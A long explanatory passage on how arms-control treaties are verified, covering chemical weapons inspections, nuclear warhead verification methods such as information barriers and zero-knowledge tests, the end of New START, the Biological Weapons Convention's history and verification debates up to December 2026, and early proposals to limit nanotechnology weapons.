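States have preferred to ask the OPCW for help without making a formal accusation. In 2018, for example, Britain asked it to identify the poison used on the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal in Salisbury. OPCW laboratories confirmed the British finding without an inspection in Russia. The OPCW has also sent missions to Germany, Iraq, Malaysia, Ukraine and Syria. Except in Syria, whose own forces were under suspicion, the host governments wanted the inspectors there, so these missions did little to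 test managed access. The possibility of a challenge inspection may still deter some cheating, but it is hard to know how much.

### Recognising a warhead

Nuclear inspectors have a harder problem if they need to confirm that an object is a warhead, because the object itself is secret. The plutonium and uranium inside it constantly give off gamma rays, and the plutonium also gives off neutrons. An expert with good detectors could use this radiation to estimate what the warhead contains and roughly how its parts are arranged.

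In July 1989 the Soviet physicist Evgeny Velikhov helped American scientists place a detector over the launch tube of a nuclear cruise missile on a Soviet warship in the Black Sea. They easily detected plutonium and uranium. They also found signs of uranium-232, which suggested that some of the uranium had been in a reactor. The Soviet government had agreed to the measurement as a gesture of openness, but few weapon designers would want a rival to make such measurements regularly.

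An attribute test, one of the two main ways to identify a warhead, checks for properties that all warheads of a certain kind should have, such as at least 2 kilograms of weapon-grade plutonium. But a lump of stored plutonium would also pass, so a state could hand over lumps and keep its warheads. Raising the minimum to 4 kilograms would force the state to give up more plutonium for each fake, but inspectors would then learn more about the design of every warhead that passed.

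A template test would detect the lump, because it compares the object with a recorded measurement of a genuine warhead of the same type. However, both sides must first agree that the reference warhead is genuine, and the recording is about as secret as the warhead. Inspectors might choose the reference warhead at random from missiles on alert, since a state is unlikely to rely on fake warheads for its defence.

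With either test, somebody has to process the secret measurements. Engineers have therefore developed information barriers, devices that measure a secret object but show inspectors only a yes or no answer.

### The Trilateral Initiative

In September 1996 the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) began working on such devices so that the IAEA could check plutonium from dismantled warheads and then make sure it never went back into weapons. Many IAEA inspectors come from countries without nuclear weapons, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty bars the nuclear powers from helping those countries build them.

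The device needed two instruments. The first measures how much plutonium-240, a minor ingredient of weapon-grade plutonium, is in the container. Plutonium-240 atoms sometimes split on their own and release neutrons in bursts, so the amount can be calculated by counting neutrons that arrive together. The second instrument uses gamma rays to measure the ratio of plutonium-240 to plutonium-239, the main ingredient. If the container holds 150 grams of plutonium-240 and the ratio is 0.06, it must hold 2.5 kilograms of plutonium-239. A computer inside the shielded equipment compares the results with agreed limits (a ratio below 0.1, say, and a mass above 2 kilograms) and turns on a green or red light, so the inspectors never see the measurements themselves.

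In August 2000, American scientists at Los Alamos demonstrated a system of this kind to Russian visitors, using a real plutonium weapon component. Attribute tests suited the Trilateral Initiative because it aimed to secure plutonium, and plutonium from a storeroom was as important to secure as plutonium from a warhead.

In September 2002 the three parties announced that they had finished the work. They had a largely complete draft of a legal agreement, but neither government put any plutonium under inspection. They had not settled how much material to submit or how long the IAEA would monitor it, and Presidents Bush and Putin seem to have cared less about the project than their predecessors had. Russian scientists at Sarov kept working on their own version, which they showed to American colleagues in 2009.

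### Britain, Norway and the problem of trusting the box

Britain and Norway began a similar project in 2007. Britain could not share warhead designs with Norway, which has no nuclear weapons, so they had to develop equipment that both could understand completely without such secrets. In June 2009 they rehearsed the dismantling of a bomb at sites in Norway, with the Norwegians playing the nuclear-armed state and the British playing the inspectors. The "bomb" contained radioactive cobalt instead of plutonium. Inspectors used seals and cameras to follow its container from room to room, and tested it with an information barrier the two countries had designed together. The countries swapped roles for an exercise in Britain in 2010, and later built a barrier that could recognise weapon-grade plutonium.

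Seals can show that nobody has swapped a container's contents, but not that it held a real warhead when it was sealed. Neither this project nor the Trilateral Initiative led to routine inspections, largely because no treaty in force has required a state to prove that a warhead is real.

Another obstacle is that both sides have to trust the same box. The host worries that it contains a hidden recorder, while the inspectors worry that it contains a hidden switch that turns the light green whatever is inside the container. The host will not want a box built by the inspectors near a warhead, and the inspectors have little reason to believe the light on a box built by the host. Nor can the inspectors take the box away to examine after the measurement, because it might still contain secret data.

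Britain and Norway addressed this by designing the box jointly and making several copies. For example, a host might supply ten boxes. The inspectors choose one at random for the measurement and take the other nine home to dismantle. If the host has rigged one box, there is a 10 per cent chance that the inspectors chose it for the measurement. If the host has rigged all ten, the inspectors will find out, provided they know what to look for.

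A modern computer chip can have billions of transistors, and a small change could easily escape notice. In 2019 Moritz Kütt and Alexander Glaser of Princeton described an information barrier built around the 6502, the processor in the Apple II home computer. The 6502 dates from 1975 and has only about 3,500 transistors, few enough for an engineer to check under a microscope. Chips made in the 1970s are also unlikely to have been secretly altered to cheat on a future arms treaty.

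### Hiding the design in the detector

Glaser had already proposed a way to avoid recording the secret at all. In *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (2014), Glaser, the computer scientist Boaz Barak and the physicist Robert Goldston adapted the zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method for convincing somebody that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Here the statement is that two warheads are the same.

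The host fires a beam of neutrons through the warhead at a grid of detectors. Dense parts of the warhead block more neutrons than light parts, so the detectors would normally produce something like an X-ray picture, which would reveal the design. To prevent this, the host secretly preloads the detectors with the negative of that picture. If a genuine warhead will add 300 counts to one detector, or pixel, and 600 to the next, the host preloads the first with 700 and the second with 400. Every pixel should then finish at about 1,000, and the inspectors see a blank grid.

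| Object and preload in one pixel | Preload | Added by the object | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine warhead, honest preload | 700 | 300 | 1,000 |
| Fake, honest preload | 700 | 450 | 1,150 |
| Fake, preload rigged to match it | 550 | 450 | 1,000 |
| Genuine warhead, rigged preload | 550 | 300 | 850 |

Neutrons arrive at random, so a total that averages 1,000 usually varies by about 32, the square root of 1,000. The fake's 1,150 exceeds the average by nearly five times that amount, and chance would produce a total that high only about twice in a million readings. A better fake that added 330 counts would reach 1,030, which looks like ordinary noise in one pixel. The inspectors could catch it by comparing many pixels or by measuring for longer. With ten times as many counts, the fake would reach 10,300 and a genuine warhead 10,000, while the usual variation would be only 100.

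The noise in the counts could also reveal the secret. If the host loaded exactly 700 counts every time, only the 300 from the warhead would vary, by about 17, and inspectors could repeat the measurement and calculate the 300 from that variation. The host therefore has to load the detectors with a neutron source, so that the preload varies randomly too. The total then varies just as a single random count of 1,000 would.

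A dishonest host could still match the preload to a fake, as in the third row of the table. To stop this, the inspectors bring in a reference warhead they trust. The host has to preload both sets of detectors before the inspectors toss a coin to decide which set goes with which object. If the rigged set ends up behind the genuine warhead, the total is 850 and the trick fails. A cheating host has a 50 per cent chance of passing one test, but less than a one in a thousand chance of passing ten.

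The detectors can be tubes of gel containing tiny droplets, which turn into visible bubbles when neutrons hit them. These tubes have no electronics to tamper with. After a successful test, the bubbles contain no secret information, so the inspectors can count them as often as they like.

In 2016 Sébastien Philippe, Goldston, Glaser and Francesco d'Errico tried the method in the laboratory. They arranged small cubes of aluminium and steel in different patterns, and the detectors distinguished matching patterns from different ones without revealing the patterns. This was a good test of the principle, but cubes are much simpler than a warhead. If the host accidentally set up a genuine warhead slightly out of position, the grid would no longer be blank and might reveal part of the outline. The method also still needs a reference warhead, as any template test does.

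### Counting under a cover

The treaties that limited nuclear forces avoided most of this by counting warheads without examining them. New START, which the United States and Russia signed in April 2010, allowed each country 1,550 deployed warheads on no more than 700 deployed missiles and bombers. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Verification of New START*, it was the first treaty to verify actual warhead numbers. START I, the 1991 treaty it replaced, assumed that each type of missile carried a fixed number of warheads, and inspectors checked only that a missile did not carry more.

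Twice a year, the two governments exchanged databases listing the numbers, types and locations of their missiles, launchers and bombers. Every missile and bomber had its own identifying mark. Russia had to give 48 hours' notice before a new solid-fuel missile left the factory at Votkinsk, so that the United States could watch for it by satellite. The Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control* explains that both countries got most of their information from their own satellites and sensors, and used inspections to confirm what the other had declared.

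Under New START, each side could carry out 18 short-notice inspections a year. Ten of these were at operational bases, where inspectors could choose one missile and count its warheads. The Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance* explains that the host could cover the re-entry vehicles, the cones that protect warheads as they fall back through the atmosphere, but inspectors still had to be able to tell how many there were. If a country had secretly put extra warheads on a tenth of its missiles, one random count would have had a 10 per cent chance of finding one of those missiles, and ten counts a 65 per cent chance.

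Covers had caused trouble before. According to a text on START I published by the U.S. Department of Defense, Russia agreed to extra measurements of the 229-centimetre cover for its SS-25 missile. It also agreed to seals and closer visual checks so that the Americans could confirm that the cover was configured the same way each time.

New START's *Annex on Inspection Activities* describes a simple way for both sides to trust the same device. Inspectors used a satellite navigation receiver supplied by the host to confirm that they were at the right missile silo. To check the receiver, they first took it to two places with known coordinates, one chosen by each side. Its readings had to be accurate to within 12 seconds of latitude and longitude, which is about 370 metres from north to south. The inspectors then sealed the receiver in a container, which the host kept until they reached the silo.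 This was much easier than checking an information barrier, because the coordinates of the test points were not secret.

The host also took any photographs, after the inspectors had approved the view through its camera. If the host said that an object on a missile was not nuclear, it could prove this with a neutron detector. The detector was needed only for objects that were not warheads, so it revealed nothing about the warheads themselves.

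The system worked well for about nine years. Each country used all 18 of its inspections in 2011, according to the State Department's *New START Treaty Implementation Update* (2012). By February 2023 they had sent each other more than 25,000 notifications.

### The end of New START

The United States and Russia paused New START inspections in March 2020 because of Covid. PBS's *U.S. accuses Russia of endangering nuclear arms treaty by denying inspections* reports that Russia refused to resume them in August 2022 in protest at American support for Ukraine. When President Putin suspended Russia's participation in the treaty the following February, no inspector had visited a base for almost three years. His conditions for returning included an end to American support for Ukraine and the inclusion of Britain and France in arms control talks, according to the Arms Control Association's *Russia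 Suspends New START*.

In May the United States published figures for its own forces as of 1 March, including 1,419 deployed warheads, and wrote "Not provided" in the Russian column. The Washington Times (2023) reported that in June the United States formally stopped Russian inspections in return, though it called its countermeasures reversible. In September 2025 Russia proposed that both sides keep to the main limits for a year after the treaty ended, but this would not have restored inspections. According to the Arms Control Association, the United States did not respond, and the treaty expired the following February.

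A new treaty might have to cover more warheads than New START did. The United States and Russia probably have more than 5,000 each, and New START's limit on deployed warheads left most of them out. In October 2020 Russia offered to freeze its total for a year, but the two governments could not agree on verification. To check such a freeze, inspectors would have to recognise warheads in storage, which information barriers and zero-knowledge tests are designed to help them do. Warheads can at least be counted individually, and a missile on alert could provide a reference to compare them against. But inspectors would also need access, and neither country has been willing to admit them since 2023.

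President Trump wants China to join too. On 19 November 2026, Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen and agreed to hold a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, according to Chinese and Russian officials cited in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi, Putin hold first-ever three-way talks* (2026). China has little reason to accept limits while its arsenal of more than 600 warheads is so much smaller than those of the United States and Russia.

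Unequal arsenals also make inspections awkward. *Trump's Nuclear Deal has a Three-Body Problem* (Averre, 2026) quotes Evgeny Buzhinsky, a retired general who ran the Russian defence ministry's treaty department, objecting that Britain would see all of Russia's forces, while Russia would see only Britain's few submarines in exchange. Rose Gottemoeller, who led the American side in the New START negotiations, suggests starting with a broad commitment to disarmament talks, without numbers or deadlines. Inspectors would have nothing to check, but China might find it easier to sign.

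## Biological weapons: what declarations achieve without inspection

States have tried a broad commitment without inspectors before. The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), which took effect in 1975, was the first treaty to ban a whole class of weapons and now has 189 members. Unlike the chemical treaty, it has no international organisation to carry it out (BWC Implementation Support Unit, *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production and Stockpiling of Bacteriological*, 2025). The Implementation Support Unit, which mostly organises meetings and collects paperwork, had three employees until the members agreed in 2022 to add a fourth.

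### Why nobody inspects

President Nixon renounced biological weapons in November 1969. His advisers considered germs too slow and unpredictable for the battlefield, and thought American nuclear weapons would deter an enemy from using biological ones. Britain had already proposed a treaty under which the United Nations would investigate suspected attacks. But the Soviet Union did not want foreign inspectors, and the United States did not insist on them, since it was only promising to give up weapons it had decided to destroy anyway. The final treaty left out Britain's proposal for UN investigations.

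A member of the Biological Weapons Convention that suspects another of breaking it can ask for consultations or complain to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto an investigation. Russia made the first such complaint in 2022, accusing the United States of running a military biological programme in Ukraine. Only China voted with Russia for an investigation, and the United States, Britain and France voted against. Russia never proved the accusation, but a permanent member that was guilty could also veto an investigation.

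Even inspectors with full access would find it hard to tell whether the germs they found were legal. The treaty bans any germs that a state holds in types or quantities that peaceful or protective purposes cannot justify, rather than listing forbidden ones. CBW Events' *The BWC Working Group* (2026), part of a series of reports by the analyst Richard Guthrie, explains that this rule, known as the general purpose criterion, covers even germs nobody has discovered yet. But it also means the same flask can be legal or illegal depending on its owner's purpose.

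An army laboratory that wants to protect soldiers from a disease has to grow the germ to test a vaccine. It may spray the germ, or a harmless substitute, into a sealed chamber to see whether masks and detectors work. If officers fear that an enemy has altered the germ, the laboratory may make an altered version to test whether the vaccine still works. A laboratory developing a weapon would do all of this too, which makes the two hard to tell apart. Civilian researchers faced the same problem when they made H5N1 bird flu more contagious in order to understand it. Weapons programmes eventually do things that defensive ones rarely need to do, such as filling bombs and training crews to drop them, but by then they may be many years old.

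### A programme that grew under the treaty

The Soviet Union signed the convention in April 1972 and began a large expansion of its weapons programme the following year. Yuri Ovchinnikov, a leading biologist, had told the leadership that the country was falling behind in genetics and that military work could help it catch up. The leadership set up a network of institutes and factories, soon called Biopreparat, which outwardly developed vaccines and medicines. Together with the military's own laboratories, the programme employed perhaps 60,000 people at its height in the 1980s.

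Many Soviet officials also assumed that the Americans were cheating. Raymond Garthoff, a former American diplomat, wrote in 2000 that the FBI had used a double agent to convince Moscow that the United States was secretly continuing its biological programme. This deception may have helped to create the Soviet programme that American officials later complained about, but how much it influenced the Soviet decision is unclear.

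In April 1979 people in the southern part of Sverdlovsk, an industrial city in the Urals now called Yekaterinburg, began dying of anthrax. At least 66 died. The authorities blamed meat from infected animals, and the KGB took away the hospital records. Reports of the deaths reached the West through Russian émigrés. In March 1980, during the treaty's first review conference, the United States asked for an explanation, and the Soviet government again blamed infected meat.

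The story was believable because anthrax often killed livestock in the region. American intelligence agencies suspected an accident at a military laboratory called Compound 19, but satellites could not show what went on inside it. In 1988 Soviet doctors toured the United States with slides and case histories. Several American scientists, including the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson, found their account plausible.

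Two pathologists in the city, Faina Abramova and Lev Grinberg, had hidden tissue samples and notes from the autopsies, which showed that the victims had breathed in the anthrax. In May 1992 President Yeltsin, who had been the Communist Party chief in Sverdlovsk during the outbreak, told a newspaper that the military had caused it. Meselson took a team to the city that June. The team used a list of the dead and interviews with their families to work out where most of the victims had been during the day in early April. Nearly all had lived or worked in a narrow strip running south from Compound 19, and animals had died in villages further along the same line. Weather records showed that the wind had blown that way on Monday 2 April.

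The false explanation lasted 13 years in a city of more than a million people. The evidence that disproved it was mostly a set of addresses and a weather report, which foreigners could have collected in 1979 if the Soviet government had let them in. Sverdlovsk is therefore good evidence for investigating suspicious outbreaks on site, but weaker evidence for routine laboratory inspections, because Compound 19 might have hidden its work from inspectors.

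Western governments learned about the rest of the programme mainly from defectors. Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in October 1989. Analysts had suspected weapons work at military sites but had not understood how much of it the supposedly civilian institutes were doing. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's deputy head, went to the United States in 1992 and later published a memoir. Other specialists dispute some of Alibek's claims, but foreign visits and Russian admissions have confirmed the general picture. The British and American governments kept Pasechnik's information secret and complained to Mikhail Gorbachev in private, partly to avoid embarrassing him while they needed his help on other matters.

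### What governments tell each other

In September 1986, when Biopreparat was at its busiest, the treaty's members agreed to reduce suspicion by exchanging information every year. They widened the exchange in 1991 and trimmed it in 2011. The table is based on the BWC Implementation Support Unit's *History and operation of the confidence-building measures* (2022).

| Form | What it asks about | Agreed |
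|---|---|---|
| A, part 1 | Laboratories with very high safety standards, or that specialise in work directly related to the treaty | 1986 |
| A, part 2 | Biological defence programmes | 1991 |
| B | Unusual outbreaks of disease | 1986 |
| C | Encouraging scientists to publish relevant research | 1986 |
| D | Contacts between scientists | 1986, dropped in 2011 |
| E | Laws and regulations | 1991 |
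| F | Past offensive and defensive programmes | 1991 |
| G | Vaccine factories | 1991 |

The part on defence programmes is the most sensitive. It covers their aims, budget and contractors, and the size, staff and publication policy of the main sites, but not research results. Form B would have covered the Sverdlovsk outbreak, but the Soviet government would presumably have repeated its false claim that contaminated meat was the cause.

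No more than half of the members filed declarations in any year before 2021, according to *BWC confidence-building measures* (Shearer, Potter and colleagues, 2024). A record 113 filed in 2024, and 108 had filed in 2025 by 12 September. In August 2025, the head of the support unit told a meeting that 35 members had never filed, down from 62 in 2020, and that about 65 per cent of the governments that had filed so far that year let only other governments read their forms (United Nations, *The Sixth Session of the Working Group*, 2025). Some of these governments may not know that their forms are restricted, because officials chose the restriction years ago and nobody has looked at it since.

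Other governments hardly read the forms either. At a workshop for the officials responsible for them, about 60 participants were polled: 59 per cent said they never or hardly ever looked at another country's forms, and 7 per cent said they did so regularly. The forms arrive in any of six languages, and the treaty's budget has no money for translation, which one estimate put at about a million dollars a year, nearly half of that budget. The support unit counts the forms but has no mandate to analyse their contents.

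Shearer and colleagues interviewed 53 experts, 38 of them from national delegations, and many worried about false or missing information in the declarations. Some of these errors and omissions are probably accidental. Governments disagree about what counts as biological defence, and the official who fills in the forms often has no legal power to make other ministries answer. The forms also concentrate on the highest-security laboratories, although scientists do much of the relevant research in less secure ones. There is no formal process for checking an answer or asking a follow-up question. The study reports experts' opinions and doesn't measure how often the forms are wrong, which nobody could do without visiting the laboratories.

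The known cases are not encouraging. The Soviet Union submitted declarations from the first round in 1987 but never mentioned that it was developing biological weapons. Russia admitted in its 1992 declaration to a past offensive programme, but American and British officials thought the account left out a great deal.

Still, filling in the forms can show a government which laboratories it has and where its laws have gaps. A neighbouring state that reads them every year might notice a new defence laboratory and ask about it. But this mainly helps states with little reason to suspect each other. The head of the support unit told delegates that the forms are not "a substitute for verification" and were not designed to assess compliance. CBW Events' *Confidence-building and transparency at WG6* (2025) reports broad agreement that they contain too little detail to do so. Asking for more detail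 might lead some governments to stop filing.

### Visits between three governments

Pasechnik's defection led to visits by an American and British team to four Biopreparat institutes in January 1991. At Obolensk, south of Moscow, the team found a steel chamber with dents that suggested explosive tests, which their hosts blamed on clumsy workmen. At Koltsovo in Siberia, a scientist told David Kelly, a British microbiologist, that the institute was working with smallpox. Koltsovo was not one of the two laboratories in the world that the World Health Organization had authorised to keep the virus. The visitors did not find a weapon, but they left convinced that Pasechnik had told the truth.

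A Soviet team visited American sites that December. Alibek, a member of the team, later wrote that he saw only abandoned buildings and peaceful research, and concluded that the Americans had stopped their biological weapons work. Military colleagues wanted the team to report the opposite. If his account is right, the visit reassured Alibek, who was willing to change his mind, but had little effect on officials who needed an American threat to justify the Soviet programme.

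In September 1992, five months after Yeltsin had banned offensive work, Russia, Britain and the United States signed a trilateral agreement. It allowed visits to non-military biological sites, where inspectors could take samples, interview staff and make recordings. Visits to military sites would follow on a reciprocal basis. American and British teams went to four more Russian sites in late 1993 and early 1994. Russian teams then visited three sites in the United States and one in Britain. Two of the American sites belonged to the drug company Pfizer, including a plant in Indiana that the US government had built during the Second World War to make biological weapons.

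The three governments never agreed on rules for the military visits. The Americans and British saw the process as a way for Russia to prove that it had ended a violation. Russian officials presented it as a way to settle suspicions on all sides and wanted equal access to American and British military sites, including some in other countries. The talks gradually ended around 1996, and the main Russian military laboratories, including the one at Sverdlovsk, are still closed to foreign inspectors.

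Reciprocity is a reasonable demand, and few governments would accept inspections imposed as a punishment. But it also let Russia protect its laboratories by asking for concessions that the others would find hard to make. Pfizer, for example, which had no weapons programme, had to let foreign officials look around its plants and then listen to their suspicions. American drug companies remembered this when diplomats proposed inspections for everyone.

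### The protocol that failed in 2001

In 1992 and 1993 a group of government experts called VEREX looked for measures that could show whether a state was developing or keeping biological weapons. It examined 21, from satellite photography to continuous on-site monitoring, and concluded that none would be enough alone but that some combinations could help. Negotiations on a legally binding protocol began in 1995. By spring 2001 the chairman, the Hungarian diplomat Tibor Tóth, had produced a compromise text of about 200 pages.

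Tóth's text would have required states to declare their biological defence programmes, their highest-security laboratories and certain factories. A new organisation would have sent small teams to declared sites chosen at random, with two weeks' notice. Members could also have asked for an investigation of a suspicious site or outbreak. Hosts could have used managed access to hide unrelated secrets, and during the random visits they would largely have decided what the visitors saw.

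On 25 July 2001 the chief American negotiator, Donald Mahley, rejected the text and said that no redrafting would fix it. His government thought the visits would almost never catch a cheat, because thousands of laboratories and factories around the world could hide illegal work, a cheat would not declare the site it used, and two weeks' notice was long enough to clean up. It also thought a visit that found nothing might make a guilty state look innocent.

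The United States also thought it had more to lose than most countries, because it had the largest biological defence programme and much of the world's biotechnology industry. Visitors might learn which diseases the army could not protect against, or how a company grew a valuable microbe. The method can be worth more than the finished drug because a competitor could use it for years. American officials also feared that some countries would use the protocol to attack export controls on biological equipment.

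European allies disagreed. They accepted that no visit could prove innocence, but they thought the combination of measures would make cheating riskier. A state with a weapons laboratory would have to either declare it and accept visits, or hide it and risk a discovery that would be damning whatever was going on inside. The Acheson-Lilienthal report had made a similar argument about uranium plants in 1946. American chemical companies had supported a treaty that gave inspectors far more access. American negotiators had also pushed to weaken the visits, so their government was partly responsible for the weakness it complained about.

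Mahley was probably right that the visits would have missed a well-hidden programme. The obvious remedy was to give inspectors more time and more power to take samples, as a panel of scientists convened by Amy Smithson of the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, recommended that year. But stronger inspections would have exposed more secrets, and the United States already thought the draft exposed too many. Coe and Vaynman describe this kind of deadlock.

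Iraq shows what inspectors with stronger powers can do. UN teams found that the country had imported far more nutrient for growing bacteria than its hospitals could have used. In July 1995, after four years of denials, Iraq admitted making germs for weapons. But the Security Council had imposed these inspections on a defeated country, and Iraq did not admit to filling bombs and missile warheads with germs until a senior official defected that August.

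*Chemical and biological weapon developments and arms control* (Zanders, Hart and Kuhlau, 2002) reports that few states had expected the United States to reject the negotiations as well as the text. On the last day of the 2001 review conference, the United States proposed ending the negotiating group's mandate, and the conference was suspended for a year. CBW Events (2025) points out that a number of delegates wanted to continue the talks without the United States, and could have done so if the group had not needed consensus. But a protocol that excluded the country with the largest biotechnology industry would have been worth much less.

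### Undeclared American projects

On 4 September 2001, six weeks after Mahley's speech, The New York Times described three secret American projects. The CIA had built and tested a copy of a small Soviet germ bomb, without live germs, to see how well it would work. A Pentagon agency had bought commercial equipment and assembled a small germ factory in Nevada to find out whether terrorists could do the same without attracting attention. The factory made only harmless bacteria. Another Pentagon agency planned to recreate an altered germ that Russian scientists had described, to check whether the American vaccine protected against it.

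The government replied that all three were defensive and legal, but its case for the bomb was the weakest. The treaty allows germs for protective purposes but bans weapons and equipment designed to use them for hostile purposes, with no exception for defence. Government lawyers had disagreed about the bomb project before it became public. Its defenders argued that a copy made for study isn't designed for a hostile purpose. Critics answered that the copy had the same design as the original, and that any state caught building a germ bomb could say it was only studying one.

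People also argued about whether the United States should have declared the projects, which it had left out of the forms it filed every year. The form on defence programmes covers work anywhere under a state's control and does not exempt intelligence agencies. But states need only summarise the programme and give details of the main sites, not list every experiment. Officials could also argue that a fuller answer would have revealed to Russia what the CIA knew about its bomb.

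The omission perhaps complied with the wording of the form, but it is hard to reconcile with the purpose of reducing suspicion. If American officials had found the same three projects in Russia, they would almost certainly have treated them as signs of a weapons programme. The United States could have declared the Nevada factory with little risk by writing that it was testing how easily terrorists could make germs and was using harmless ones.

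Some critics suspected that Washington had rejected the protocol in order to protect these projects. This is possible, because the protocol would have made declarations of defence programmes compulsory, but the American objections predated the newspaper story by several years.

Later that month somebody began posting letters containing anthrax to American journalists and politicians, and five people died. The FBI eventually blamed a scientist at the US Army's biological defence laboratory. He killed himself in 2008 before any trial, and some experts still doubt that he did it. The government responded by spending billions of dollars a year on biological defence. The work was mostly open and useful, but it left foreign governments wondering what many more American laboratories were doing.

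### President Trump's proposal

For more than two decades after 2001, American officials avoided commitments on verifying the treaty, so it was a surprise when President Trump told the UN General Assembly on 23 September 2025 that the United States would lead an effort to enforce it by pioneering "an AI verification system that everyone can trust". The Kremlin's spokesman called the idea "brilliant in itself", according to Responsible Statecraft's *Could bioweapons be center of gravity for US-Russia talks?* In *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump's UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity*, Fluegel (2025) of the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, advised diplomats to worry less about the technical details and use the president's interest while it lasted.

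The initiative came with few details. The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed* (2026), by the veteran arms control analyst Jean Pascal Zanders, notes that the passage took up less than two minutes of a 58-minute speech and that the government published no background paper. According to SIPRI's *Biological weapons and health security threats*, the United States later encouraged other countries to join the initiative. On 15 December it held a lunchtime event in Geneva, and the flyer, *Modern Tools for Modern Threats* (2025), listed "What exactly is AI?" among the questions for discussion. Thomas DiNanno, the under secretary of state for arms control, suggested that AI could help governments fill in their forms, flag worrying research, watch supply chains and screen DNA orders. Zanders reports that DiNanno turned to verification itself only at the end and did not connect it with AI.

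A language model could translate all of the roughly 2,300 forms that states have filed since 1987 and compare them with scientific papers, job advertisements and satellite photographs. Today's general-purpose models don't need special training for this, although some of the experts whom Shearer and colleagues interviewed in 2023 and early 2024 doubted that there were enough forms to train an AI system on. Members would have to decide whether to let a company's software read the restricted forms.

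Finding a secret weapons programme is much harder. Suppose five of 10,000 relevant laboratories are hiding weapons work, and an AI system flags 99 per cent of the guilty ones and only 1 per cent of the innocent. Even a system this accurate would flag about 100 innocent laboratories along with the five guilty ones. Inspectors would have to visit them to tell which were which, and the treaty has no inspectors. A system that reads documents is also limited to what people have written down and left accessible. In Sverdlovsk, the best evidence was in confiscated hospital files and in tissue samples that two pathologists had hidden.

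Rivals might not trust the system either, especially if Washington could not explain a model's accusation without revealing its own intelligence.

### The road to the 2027 review conference

The treaty's members returned to verification in 2022, when they set up a Working Group to strengthen the treaty. The group covers seven topics and decides everything by consensus. Members hoped it would finish by the end of 2025, but it did not. Russia's procedural objections cut the annual meeting that December to one day, with no substantive discussion, according to CBW Events' *A brief Meeting of States Parties and a chance for more consultations* (2025).

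At the February 2026 session, delegates broadly agreed that the 2027 review conference should create another group, open to all members, to work on compliance and verification. They disagreed about its scope. The United States wanted to limit it to the ban itself and the destruction of existing weapons. Many others wanted it to be broader, and some wanted to include the treaty's promise to share biology for peaceful purposes.

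This last dispute is old. Some countries want easier access to biological materials and equipment, while others want to keep the right to refuse exports that could contribute to weapons, as NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) explains. Under the consensus rule, any country can hold up an agreement on verification until it gets what it wants on trade.

Guthrie's *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (CBW Events, 2026) describes an August session that began badly. Delegates refused to confirm in public some of the wording they had accepted in private, and the United States queried a reference to "legally-binding" measures. The mood improved once they split into small groups. By the end of the week they had agreed, formally or informally, on 93.5 per cent of the draft report, including the whole section on the yearly forms. But they can still withdraw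 their agreement to any part if the whole report fails. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who had presided over the 2022 conference, warned that without an agreement in December "the whole process risks imploding".

Any new group will also face newer science than the negotiators did in 2001. The International Science Council's *Strengthening compliance and verification under the Biological Weapons Convention* (2025) argues that lists of dangerous germs and inspections of buildings are increasingly inadequate. Scientists can now do in a small laboratory some of the work that once needed large stocks of germs. The Working Group's chairman opened the August session by mentioning recent reports that researchers had used AI to design viruses not found in nature.

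The last scheduled session opened on 7 December 2026, and delegates had five days to settle the rest of the text. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, reminded them in a video message that the treaty still has no way to verify compliance, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026). If the delegates agree and the review conference accepts their report, the new group will start considering which verification methods might work, the question that VEREX took up in 1992.

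## Nanotechnology weapons: rules proposed before the weapons exist

States banned biological weapons after several of them had already built some. Since the 1980s, a few scientists have wanted to agree on limits for nanotechnology weapons before anyone has them. At that stage no army depends on the weapons, no company makes money from them, and inspectors would find fewer secrets. But it is also harder to say what to ban, and few people are frightened enough to insist on a ban.

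Limits on nuclear weapons came late. According to the Stanley Center, an American policy institute, officials recognized the dangers after Hiroshima and the Cuban missile crisis, then wrote the first limits, and only later agreed on inspections and cuts. The 1995 protocol against laser weapons designed to blind people permanently is probably the best example of an early ban. A Chinese company was already offering such a weapon for sale, but no army relied on them, and anyone could imagine the injury. The protocol does not provide for inspections.

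### Powders, coatings and robot insects

The National Science and Technology Council's *National Nanotechnology Initiative Supplement to the President's 2026 Budget* (2026) puts the scale of nanotechnology at roughly 1 to 100 nanometres. A sheet of paper is about 100,000 nanometres thick. Materials can behave differently at this scale, partly because smaller grains have more surface area for their weight. Making the grains of aluminium powder a hundredth as wide gives the same weight of metal a hundred times the surface area. Aluminium burns at its surface, so the finer powder burns much faster in an explosive or a rocket.

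Most publicly known military work is of this kind. In 2023 the Pentagon paid small companies to develop infrared windows for hypersonic vehicles, coatings that protect electronics from interference, and materials that hide combat vehicles from several types of sensor. Some earlier plans were more ambitious. In 2002 the US Army gave the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) $50 million over five years for unclassified research towards a battle suit, which soldiers still don't have. The suit was meant to stop bullets, detect poisons and stiffen around a wound.

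Very small robots use nanotechnology mainly in their chips, sensors and artificial muscles. *This featherweight, flying robot carries its own sensors and computers* (Zewe, 2026) describes a flapping-wing robot from MIT that can land on a sunflower. Its electronics weigh 244 milligrams, but it still needs an external power source. Other researchers fit electronics to living insects. *The world's 9 weirdest real-life cyborg insects* (Burns, 2026) describes an American group that implanted electrodes in hawkmoth pupae, so that the adult moths emerged with the electrodes built into their flight muscles.

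In *Engines of Creation* (1986), the American engineer Eric Drexler described "assemblers", molecular machines that would place molecules wherever a program specified. With the right program they could copy themselves, and the copies could do the same. Nobody has built one. Open Philanthropy, an American grant-maker, points out that carbon nanotubes and folded DNA count as nanotechnology but do not let anyone program the manufacture of large objects. The chemist Richard Smalley, a Nobel laureate, argued in 2001 that self-copying mechanical robots of this size were impossible. Drexler disagreed, and a published exchange between them two years later settled little.

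### What the budgets leave out

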